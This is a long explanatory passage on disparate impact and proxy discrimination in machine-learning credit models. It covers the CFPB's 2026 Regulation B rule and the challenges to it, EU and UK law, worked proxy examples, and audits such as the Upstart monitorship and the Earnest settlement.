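Some analysts count the applicant in the earlier example as 67% of a person in B and 33% of a person in A, instead of assigning a single label. This keeps information that a single label would lose, but it can hide disparities among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If they all have a 67% probability of being in B, the method gives both groups the same approval rate among them, even if the lender approved every member of A and refused every member of B.

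Industry groups asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, to confirm that lenders may keep checking themselves with estimates like these. The CFPB declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that ended disparate impact under that regulation. The agency wrote that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had no authority to tell lenders how to comply with other laws.

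### The three-step legal test

A disparity is only the start of a disparate-impact case. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers more often and had no proven connection to the job. Applied to lending, the argument has three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The person suing identifies a neutral practice, such as a model, an input or a cutoff, and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
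2. **Business justification.** The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity.

In the two-group example, an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 would support the first step. The lender would answer that the applicants it refused would have defaulted at rates of 35% in group A and 44% in group B, well above its break-even rate of 25%. That is a strong justification, and most lenders with an accurate model could offer a similar one. Cases about such models are therefore likely to be decided at the third step, where the question is whether another model could have met the lender's needs.

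Intent is irrelevant at every step. This matters for neural networks because nobody chooses the combinations of inputs a network learns to use, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove why it learned them.

### The CFPB's 2026 reading of the law

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In November, the CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21.

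Regulation B now provides that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Disparate treatment remains illegal. Using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic is also illegal, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. On the CFPB's reading, a lender therefore does not violate ECOA if its network disadvantages a group unintentionally.

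The CFPB bases that reading on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if covering it fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. It prohibits lenders from acting to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics, which the CFPB takes to mean intentional discrimination.

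*Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reached the same conclusion in June. The office argues that a lender who ignores a characteristic would make the same decision if the applicant didn't have it, so the decision can't be "on the basis of" that characteristic. The office had informally told the CFPB in 2018 that the opposite reading was reasonable. At that time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and the office now looks for the single best reading.

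Critics of the rule also rely on ECOA's text. NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* three years before Congress used them in ECOA. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cites *Griggs* as a guide and states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. ECOA also requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional. Critics add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

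The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot add words to a statute, and that the damages clause may distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless. It also gives little weight to past court decisions. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under ECOA, but they discussed the statute's text only briefly, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that the statute covers disparate impact without deciding the question.

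The hardest problem for the CFPB's argument is the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending. Its wording is close to ECOA's and contains no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB's answer relies on an exemption in the same section that allows property appraisers to consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA's exemptions instead permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system. This difference is real, but it is a weak reason to read such similar wording in opposite ways, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

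Many opponents of the CFPB's proposal told the agency that disparate impact matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The agency replied that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit. It also fears that lenders will balance outcomes by race to avoid liability, which it thinks may violate the Constitution. Critics answered that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing so, and that a lender, unlike a university with limited places, can approve one applicant without rejecting another.

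### The court challenges

The rule faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC, the alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB skipped required steps and ignored substantive comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so the rule took effect on schedule.

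Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on October 29. NCLC helps represent them, so its account of the law comes from one side of the dispute. The first case was still under way then, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the new one as widening the fight.

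While both cases continue, an applicant can still sue a lender under ECOA and ask the judge to recognise disparate impact. The CFPB changed its regulation, but only Congress can change the statute, and courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading. However, the applicant would have to persuade the judge that the CFPB is wrong, which makes such a case riskier and more expensive than it was before July.

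The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Outside credit, the Justice Department rescinded disparate-impact provisions in its own regulations in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

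### Mortgages and state law

Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. The act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, but not credit cards, car loans or ordinary personal loans. Unlike ECOA, it protects disability and family status but not age, marital status or income from public assistance. An applicant therefore can't use the act to claim that a mortgage model disadvantages older people.

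In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a regulation that set out who must prove what in disparate-impact cases. It proposed removing the regulation in January 2026 (HUD, 2026). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), the department does not claim that disparate-impact suits are invalid and would leave the courts to decide how the doctrine works. If the regulation is removed, cases would continue but become less predictable. HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination, so private plaintiffs and states are likely to bring a larger share of the remaining cases.

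State law matters most for other kinds of loans. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. NCLC describes the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. Massachusetts settled a case over a lender's AI model in 2025.

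The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026). A victory for the association could weaken similar rules elsewhere.

For now, a nationwide lender has good reason to keep measuring disparities. A commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks' compliance programmes would barely change, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. A lender that makes only personal loans, in states without disparate-impact laws, has much less reason to continue.

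### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination, and it has had no reversal like the American one. A neutral rule or practice is unlawful, regardless of intent, if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify it. EU directives apply this test to race, ethnic origin and sex in services offered to the public, including loans. They don't extend it to age, religion or disability outside employment, though many member states' own laws do.

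The justification is harder to establish under EU and British law than under the American test. EU law requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary", while British law requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Both make the lender address less discriminatory alternatives as part of its defence, whereas under the American test the person suing usually has to prove that one exists. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a largely Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the EU's Court of Justice told the national court to check whether less restrictive measures would have worked.

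In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 covers a wider range of characteristics in services, including disability and religion. It makes an exception for age in financial services, if any risk assessment based on age uses relevant information from a source the lender can reasonably rely on. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that people alleging indirect discrimination must show that a practice disadvantages their group, but need not explain why. That could help an applicant challenge a neural network whose workings nobody can fully explain.

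The applicant would still need figures on how each group fared, which are often missing. European data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin, and BISG depends on American census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods.

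## Proxy variables and what a model can infer

Lenders usually leave race and ethnicity out of their models, but other inputs can carry much of the same information. A proxy variable is an input, or combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected characteristic the lender withholds from the model. "Proxy" also has two narrower senses, and people arguing about fair lending often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by the word.

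### Three meanings of "proxy"

Broadly defined, a proxy is any variable that correlates with a protected group. By that standard, almost everything in a credit file is a proxy to some degree. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many variables. The strength of a correlation also depends on the area examined. In Tschantz's hypothetical example, a variable has no correlation with race across the state of Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta.

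A deliberate proxy is a variable that someone chose in order to help or harm a group. The amended Regulation B forbids only this kind of proxy.

A proxy is a variable that predicts default partly because it reveals group membership. Suppose members of group B have less family wealth to fall back on, and the lender has no data on that wealth. They will default more often than members of group A with identical files, so any input that reveals who belongs to B will improve the model's predictions. According to Tschantz, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for the use of a variable because of what it reveals about the group. A model can use a variable this way without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever reduces the model's errors.

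The table applies the three meanings to four possible inputs.

| Input | Did someone choose it to discriminate? | Does it correlate with a group? | Does it stand in for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Yes, if the lender picks areas in order to avoid the people who live there | Strongly in segregated cities, weakly elsewhere | Probably in part, though local house prices and job losses also affect repayment |
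| College attended | Yes, if the lender excludes historically Black colleges to avoid their graduates | Strongly for those colleges, weakly for many large universities | In part, unless graduates' earnings explain the whole effect |
| Income | Rarely, since the lender has an obvious reason to want it | Yes, on average | Probably little, if higher earners repay more reliably within each group |
| Merchant name in a payment history | Rarely, since nobody selects the names one by one | Strongly for a few, such as a halal butcher | Most likely where the shop reveals little about the customer's finances |

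Whether an input acts as a proxy depends on the lender's other data as well as on the input itself. Postcode may stop acting as a proxy for race once the model has good data on wealth. A lender can also introduce a proxy indirectly, as the student lender Earnest did when it used the average default rate at an applicant's college.

### The argument that a blind model cannot discriminate

Lenders sometimes defend a model by pointing out that it is blind to race. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

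1. The model does not receive race as an input.
2. A characteristic that is not an input cannot affect the model's output.
3. To discriminate is to let race affect a decision.
4. Therefore, the model cannot discriminate.

Anyone with the list of inputs can check the first premise, and it is usually true. The second is true in the sense that changing only the race recorded on an application would not change the PD. But the model can still give two groups different PDs because of their race if its other inputs reveal applicants' race.

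Suppose 400 people apply for the $10,000 loan, half from group A and half from group B. The lender knows whether they live in the north or south of the city and whether they shop at supermarket X or Y. Most members of group B live near a branch of X in the north and near a branch of Y in the south. Group A has the opposite pattern. The default rate is 28% in group B and 20% in group A, wherever they live or shop.

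| Home and supermarket | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | PD from both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, X | 10 | 90 | 27.2% |
| North, Y | 90 | 10 | 20.8% |
| South, X | 90 | 10 | 20.8% |
| South, Y | 10 | 90 | 27.2% |

Neither input alone indicates who belongs to B. Half the people in the north and half the customers of X belong to B, so a model that uses only one input gives everyone a PD of 24%. With a cutoff of 25%, the lender approves all 400.

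Together, the two inputs correctly identify an applicant's group 90% of the time. A lender using a model that combines them refuses everyone in the first and last rows, so it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The adverse impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.11, although the model never receives anyone's race. The lender also gains from the change, because it expects to lose $176 on each loan with a PD of 27.2%.

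An ordinary scorecard would miss this pattern, but a decision tree can capture it with two splits, and a neural network can learn it without anyone specifying the combination. Real data rarely contains such a clear pattern, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak signals.

The third premise is only one possible definition of discrimination, which covers disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Even on this narrow definition, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people choose the model's inputs. A lender that added supermarket data to keep out group B would be discriminating deliberately, even if its model were blind to group membership.

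A lender might discover the pattern by accident and keep it. The official commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC quotes, covers criteria "applied" with discriminatory intent as well as those designed with it, so a lender that keeps the pattern because it excludes group B would seem to break the rule. A lender that keeps it only because it is profitable probably would not, though it could still face a disparate-impact claim over a home loan or under some state laws.

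### Predicting the protected characteristic

The simplest test for proxies is to try to predict the protected characteristic from the credit model's inputs. The lender takes applicants whose group it knows or can estimate, trains a second model to predict the group, and measures its AUC on other applicants. In the supermarket example, home and supermarket each give an AUC of 0.5 alone, but together they give 0.9. A lender that tests its inputs one at a time would therefore miss the proxy. The second model should be at least as flexible as the credit model, or it may not detect combinations of inputs that the credit model can use.

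A high AUC shows that the inputs could reveal the group, but not that the credit model uses them that way. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore look for parts of a model that both correlate closely with the protected characteristic and substantially influence the output. An input that almost identifies race but moves PDs by a hundredth of a percentage point would fail the second condition. A part that meets both conditions may still predict default for other reasons. For example, income can correlate with race and strongly affect the score without being a stand-in for race.

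The test is also less reliable when the lender has to estimate race with BISG, which infers it from surname and address. The postcode will help predict the estimate even if it is only weakly related to the person's actual race, because the estimate is partly based on address.

US lenders can apparently still run such tests. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB signalled that lenders may continue proxy analysis and monitor outcomes by group.

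Hurlin and colleagues found that removing a suspect variable and retraining the model doesn't necessarily restore fairness and can greatly reduce accuracy, as Atif and Giudici (2026) describe in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. One reason is that correlated variables can take the removed variable's place.

### Training with the characteristic, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to separate an input's own predictive power from what it reveals about group membership. Developers include the protected characteristic in the training data, so the model can learn its effect directly instead of attributing it to a proxy such as postcode. When scoring applicants, the lender uses the same average value of that characteristic for everyone.

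For a neural network or any other model, write *f(i, x)* for the PD of an applicant with inputs *x* who belongs to group *i*. An accurate model that is blind to the group computes

Σᵢ P(i | x) f(i, x)

where P(i | x) is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group *i*. The model may never calculate this probability explicitly, but its predictions have to reflect it. Pope and Sydnor's approach corresponds to replacing it with fixed weights αᵢ that add up to 1:

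Σᵢ αᵢ f(i, x)

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of the people in postcode Z belong to B, compared with 20% elsewhere.

| Area | PD for A | PD for B | Blind model | Weights of 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode Z | 12% | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 20% | 12% | 15% |

The blind model gives people in postcode Z a PD 8 percentage points higher than people elsewhere. Living there accounts for only 2 of those points, which is the difference between two members of the same group when one lives in Z and the other doesn't. The other 6 points arise because the address helps predict group membership, and using fixed weights removes them. In the supermarket example, where the inputs don't predict default within either group, the same method gives everyone a PD of 24%.

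The lender loses some accuracy, because about 20% of applicants from postcode Z will default but their new PD is 17%. Dropping postcode altogether would give everyone a PD of 16% and lose the genuine 2-point difference too. Pope and Sydnor claim this advantage for their method over banning contentious variables outright. They illustrated the method with data from a US programme that identifies unemployed workers who may need help finding a job, so lenders would still have to establish how much accuracy they would lose by using it in credit.

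Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, calls the version with fixed weights "mistaken identity" because the decision-maker must act as if everyone had the same blended identity. In Zhu's theoretical model, rules of this kind can benefit the disadvantaged group in every unfair equilibrium, that is, where unequal treatment would otherwise persist.

The method needs each borrower's group in the training data, information that most US lenders lack outside mortgages. If a lender estimates race instead, errors in the estimates would leave some of the stand-in effect in place. The method also does not remove disparities that come from the inputs themselves. If living in postcode Z really adds 2 points to a person's PD, group B will still have a higher average PD because more of its members live there. Some methods for finding less discriminatory alternatives go further and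 reduce a proxy's effect during training.

### Proxies in learned embeddings

A reviewer can at least ask why a lender wants each named column in a table. The numbers in a transaction model's embedding have no names, and information about a group may be spread across all of them, so dropping one number would probably remove little of that information.

Pretraining can also lead the network to learn about groups before it is trained on any default data. The network can better predict a customer's next payment if it captures which shops they use, when they donate to a church or mosque, and how their spending changes around religious holidays. An embedding that captures these habits can reveal religion or ethnicity even if the data doesn't explicitly list either. Leaving out merchant names removes the most obvious clues, but amounts and dates may still reveal some of the same habits.

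A lender can adapt the prediction test by training a small model, called a probe, to predict the group from the embedding. Comparing the probe's AUC with that of a similar model trained on the table columns shows how much group information the payments add. If the probe fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so a single failure is weak evidence that the embedding contains no group information.

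To test whether the credit model uses that information, the lender can change a payment and rescore the customer. It might replace a halal butcher's name with another butcher's, keeping the amount and date. If the PD changes consistently across many customers, the name affects their scores. This test can miss patterns that run through dozens of payments, and replacing all those payments may produce a history unlike any real customer's.

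Averaging out the characteristic also works less well the more the inputs reveal about it. If payment histories identify group B almost perfectly, the network gains little from an explicit group label during training, because the embedding already contains that information. The PD may then barely change when the lender switches the label from B to A at scoring. The network also has few members of A with similar histories from which to learn what the PD should be.

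### Fuster and colleagues on US mortgages

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied how much of an advantage better models gain by inferring race. They used data on about nine million American mortgages made from 2009 to 2013, linking lenders' official reports, which include borrowers' race and ethnicity, to repayment records. They counted a loan as a default if it fell 90 days behind within three years.

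The researchers compared an ordinary logistic regression, a more flexible one that divides inputs such as the credit score into bands, and a random forest. They first trained all three without race as an input. The random forest ranked borrowers slightly better than the ordinary logistic regression, with an AUC of about 0.86 compared with 0.85.

The random forest was less likely to lower the estimated probability of default (PD) for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for White and Asian borrowers. The researchers then simulated a competitive market in which lenders use the PDs to decide whom to approve and what interest rate to charge. Switching to the random forest slightly increased the share of applicants who got a loan and slightly narrowed the differences in approval between groups. However, the main disparity was in interest rates, which a study of approvals alone would have missed.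 The switch widened the differences in rates both between groups and among borrowers within the same group.

A flexible model can produce such changes in two ways. It can reconstruct race from the other inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. It can also fit the relationship between an ordinary input and default more accurately, and this can hurt one group even if race adds no information.

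An invented example illustrates the second mechanism. Suppose 300 borrowers are split equally among low, medium and high debt. Their true default rates are 4%, 6% and 20%, and the two groups have the same rate at each debt level. A straight-line model predicts 2%, 10% and 18%, while a flexible model predicts all three rates correctly.

| Group | Low, medium and high debts | Average PD, straight line | Average PD, flexible model |
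|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 80 and 35 people | 10% | 8.8% |
| B | 65, 20 and 65 people | 10% | 11.2% |

Group B does worse under the flexible model because more of its members have debts at the two levels where the straight-line model underestimated the risk of default. The flexible model has not inferred anything about group membership.

Fuster and colleagues added race to the models as an explicit input to separate the two mechanisms. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from reconstructing race, a simple model given race directly should have gained much of the same advantage, but it gained very little. They concluded that greater flexibility accounted for most of the change in interest rates. Removing proxies would therefore have done little to reduce the additional disparity they found.

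This is good evidence that a more accurate model need not be detecting race, but it comes from one type of loan and a fairly short table of inputs. The researchers did not test a neural network that reads merchant names, which would have far more information for inferring a borrower's group. The repayment records also cover only people who got a mortgage, a problem known as selective labels.

### Bono and colleagues on UK borrowers

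Results from British data are more reassuring. *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring* (Bono, Croxson and Giles, 2021) is a study by researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They used the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression to ensembles, which combine many simpler models. They then compared the models' accuracy and error rates across groups defined by gender, race, health and deprivation.

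The ensembles were more accurate overall than logistic regression and did as well on these measures of fairness. Both kinds of model still performed differently for different groups.

The two studies may disagree mainly because they measured different things. Bono and colleagues asked whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, while Fuster and colleagues asked whose PDs and interest rates go up. In the example with debts, the flexible model is more accurate for both groups, so a comparison of accuracy would favour it. Yet group B's average PD rises from 10% to 11.2% and its members would pay more interest on average, so both findings could be true of the same lender.

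The borrowers also differ. A flexible model's effect on a group depends on how that group's debts, incomes and credit histories are distributed, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern among American mortgage borrowers and people in British credit files. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers would have to apply both sets of measures to the same loans.

Atif and Giudici's results fit the British finding that disparities can survive a change of model. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network on US mortgage applications, without race as an input. For all four models, they rejected the hypothesis that errors were distributed equally across racial groups. They tried removing individual inputs but couldn't trace the disparity to any single one. By their measure, the tree-based models best combined accuracy and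 fairness. But the outcome in this dataset is whether a lender refused the application, so the study shows how well the models predict lenders' decisions, not repayment.

### When a correlated variable reflects ability to repay

Lenders have a strong defense for using income even though it correlates with race, because people need money to repay a loan. Income would help predict default even if every borrower were the same race, so its usefulness doesn't depend on revealing a borrower's group. Banning every input that correlates with race would leave lenders with almost nothing to distinguish careful borrowers from overstretched ones, which could hurt reliable applicants in every group.

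Researchers who study cause and effect have a version of this defence. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a criterion called "no unresolved discrimination". It allows a protected characteristic to affect a prediction only through "resolving variables", the inputs people accept as legitimate grounds for a decision. If income is a resolving variable and postcode is not, a lender may give group B higher PDs because its members earn less, but not because of where they live.

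Critics can accept that income predicts repayment and still object to treating it as neutral. If employers underpay members of group B, the lower pay makes loans harder for them to repay, and an accurate model carries the effects of that discrimination into lending decisions. Statistics can't settle whether a lender should have to compensate for this.

The defence is weaker for postcode than for income, even for someone who cares only about risk. An area's average may be badly wrong about a particular applicant. In the earlier example, only 2 of the 8 points that the blind model added for living in postcode Z reflected a difference between people in the same group. A lender that says postcode captures ability to repay can check by adding direct measures, such as income and bank balances, and seeing how well postcode still predicts repayment within each group. If it adds nothing, the lender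 can drop it without losing accuracy. If it still helps, it may be picking up a real local risk, such as a large employer about to close, and the lender has a better case for keeping it.

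## What audits and studies of lenders have found

Outsiders' findings about a lender's model depend on how much of it they can see. Lawyers and regulators have examined the inputs, scores and decisions at a few lenders. Journalists and economists have relied on public mortgage records, which contain decisions but no credit scores. Researchers have also given loan files to general-purpose language models to see how the models' answers vary with the applicant's race or sex.

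### How a law firm came to test Upstart's model

The most detailed public audit of a machine-learning lender is that of Upstart. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people from historically Black colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The agreement set a term of two years from the monitor's first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm issued four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024), published in March 2024.

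Before the tests began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' entrance-test scores. It also created a separate income scale for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000. A college on the separate scale whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college on the main scale whose graduates earn $55,000. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so its results neither confirm nor refute the original complaint.

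Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, got far more access than outsiders usually do. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes how the firm and its technical consultants built a working copy of the model's core and used it to search for alternative models. Upstart then retrained the promising ones on its own systems to check the results. The safeguards for confidential data made this process much slower than an internal test.

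Upstart doesn't collect applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it with BISG, counting each person partly in several groups. The monitor inferred sex from first names and calculated age from dates of birth.

The model predicts default and early repayment, since a loan repaid early earns less interest. Upstart converts the predictions into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan. It then refuses applicants whose APR would exceed the maximum at every partner bank they qualify for. To isolate the model's effect, the monitor assumed the same loan amount and term for everyone and applied the limits of one large partner bank. It left out people no partner bank would have considered, such as those with a recent bankruptcy.

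### Approval and price gaps at Upstart

The monitor looked for gaps that were unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter. It counted approval gaps as large enough when the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and APR gaps when the standardized mean difference was above 0.30. The table shows the results for applicants in the first quarter of 2021.

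| Group | Approvals | APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Ratio below 0.90 | Higher, but within the threshold |
| Women | Less favourable, but within the threshold | Higher, but within the threshold |
| Hispanic applicants | Favourable | Higher, but within the threshold |
| Asian and Pacific Islander applicants | Favourable | Favourable |
| Applicants aged 62 or over | Favourable | Favourable |

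A second analysis, of applicants from the third quarter of 2021, gave consistent results. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) adds Upstart's own figures for early 2022. In those figures, Hispanic applicants also had a small approval gap, but Black applicants were still the only group with a ratio below 0.90. Relman Colfax withheld many specific results from the public reports to protect Upstart's business secrets.

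Upstart Network's independent monitor found some pricing disparities but none above its threshold, a result that the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) summarizes as no pricing disparities. If APRs had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, for instance, a group could pay 2.3 points more on average without exceeding the threshold.

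Whether a gap appears in prices or in approvals also depends on the bank's maximum APR. If the model prices an applicant at 34%, a bank with a 36% maximum makes an expensive loan, which adds to the price gap, while a bank with a 30% maximum refuses the applicant, which adds to the approval gap. The monitor's test bank had the highest maximum APR of Upstart's partners, so approval gaps could have been larger at banks with lower maximums.

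The monitor, Relman Colfax, deliberately didn't adjust these figures for credit history or income, so they don't show that Upstart treated equally creditworthy people differently. It reasoned that adjusting would hide the effect of the inputs it wanted to examine. Even if a credit score has a sound business purpose, another might predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap. Relman Colfax drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had broken the law, and said such gaps are common in the credit models it tests.

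### What the proxy tests could detect

The monitor also checked whether individual inputs were proxies for race, sex or age. It ran the prediction test described earlier and ranked the inputs by how much each helped to predict the characteristic. For any strong predictor of race, it planned to retrain the credit model with and without that input, separately for White and non-White applicants. An input that predicts default only because it reveals race should not improve the model's predictions when all the applicants belong to the same group.

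No single input meaningfully predicted race. Several could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, which is common because credit files record how long people have held their accounts. The monitor found no evidence that these inputs were useful mainly because they reflected age, but it recommended stronger limits on some of them. A lender can, for example, treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old.

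The tests could not examine the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, so they would have missed a proxy like the pairing of home and supermarket in the earlier example. The monitor acknowledged this limit and suggested that Upstart weigh the benefits of its complex model against the risk of undetected proxies.

The audit called the system an "AI/ML" model, a label that covers boosted trees as well as neural networks. It used XGBoost as a simplified stand-in for one side experiment. The audit is therefore good evidence about a complex commercial model, but not about deep learning specifically.

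### Upstart's answer and the end of the monitorship

Upstart told National Mortgage News that gaps in approval for Black applicants were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", and called its own model one of the fairest on the market. It adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the monitorship ended without agreement on how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up for a less discriminatory model. Upstart had also proposed a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it.

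In its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart compared its current model with a traditional seven-input model by simulating decisions on all its 2025 applicants.

| Applicants | Extra approvals with Upstart's model | Reduction in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 33% |
| Black | 52% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 31% |

Upstart's comparison and the monitor's finding can both be right. For example, if the traditional model approved Black applicants at 70% of the overall rate, raising approvals by 52% for them and 41% overall would lift that figure only to about 75%. Upstart also chose and built the traditional model and trained it on loans made through its own platform, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an independent test.

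Audits of Upstart's model have lagged behind changes to it. The company replaced the version under test before the monitor had finished looking for alternatives to it. According to the CFPB, Upstart had earlier held a "no-action letter" that shielded its algorithm from federal fair-lending charges, and it asked to give up the letter so that it could change the model. The version in the 2025 comparison dates from December 2025, more than three years after the last applicants the monitor reported on. According to its *Fair lending* page, Upstart still tests its models and shares the results with its partner banks.

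### Earnest's college default rates and refusal rules

Massachusetts used its legal powers to examine the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement, the Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes what investigators say they found in the company's policies, models and internal messages. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing and denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

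Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the default rate at the applicant's college, a figure that the US Department of Education calculates. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Its settlement with Earnest gives no approval rates, so readers can't judge the size of the gap.

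Another allegation is that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). This rule was outside the model, and Earnest applied it before assessing an applicant's ability to repay.

Some of the alleged problems came from Earnest's underwriters, who until 2018 could in practice override the model on both approval and price, with no written guidance on when to do so. For example, an underwriter might offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a leading law firm. According to the office, Earnest also built its model for new student loans partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can learn the underwriters' inconsistencies along with their good judgments.

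The office calls all these systems "artificial intelligence models", but its definition covers any program that automates underwriting decisions. It describes the refinancing model as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people chose by hand. The case is therefore about old-fashioned scoring, but a lender with a neural network can still learn from it, mainly about testing. According to the office, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The company's policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

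Earnest must now test its models every year and keep documentation of its automated lending decisions for four years. It must also keep data on each application's inputs, prediction and outcome, and on each loan's price and repayment history. An auditor would need those records to calculate the disparity, which the settlement does not quantify.

### Equal files and unequal totals in the Apple Card inquiry

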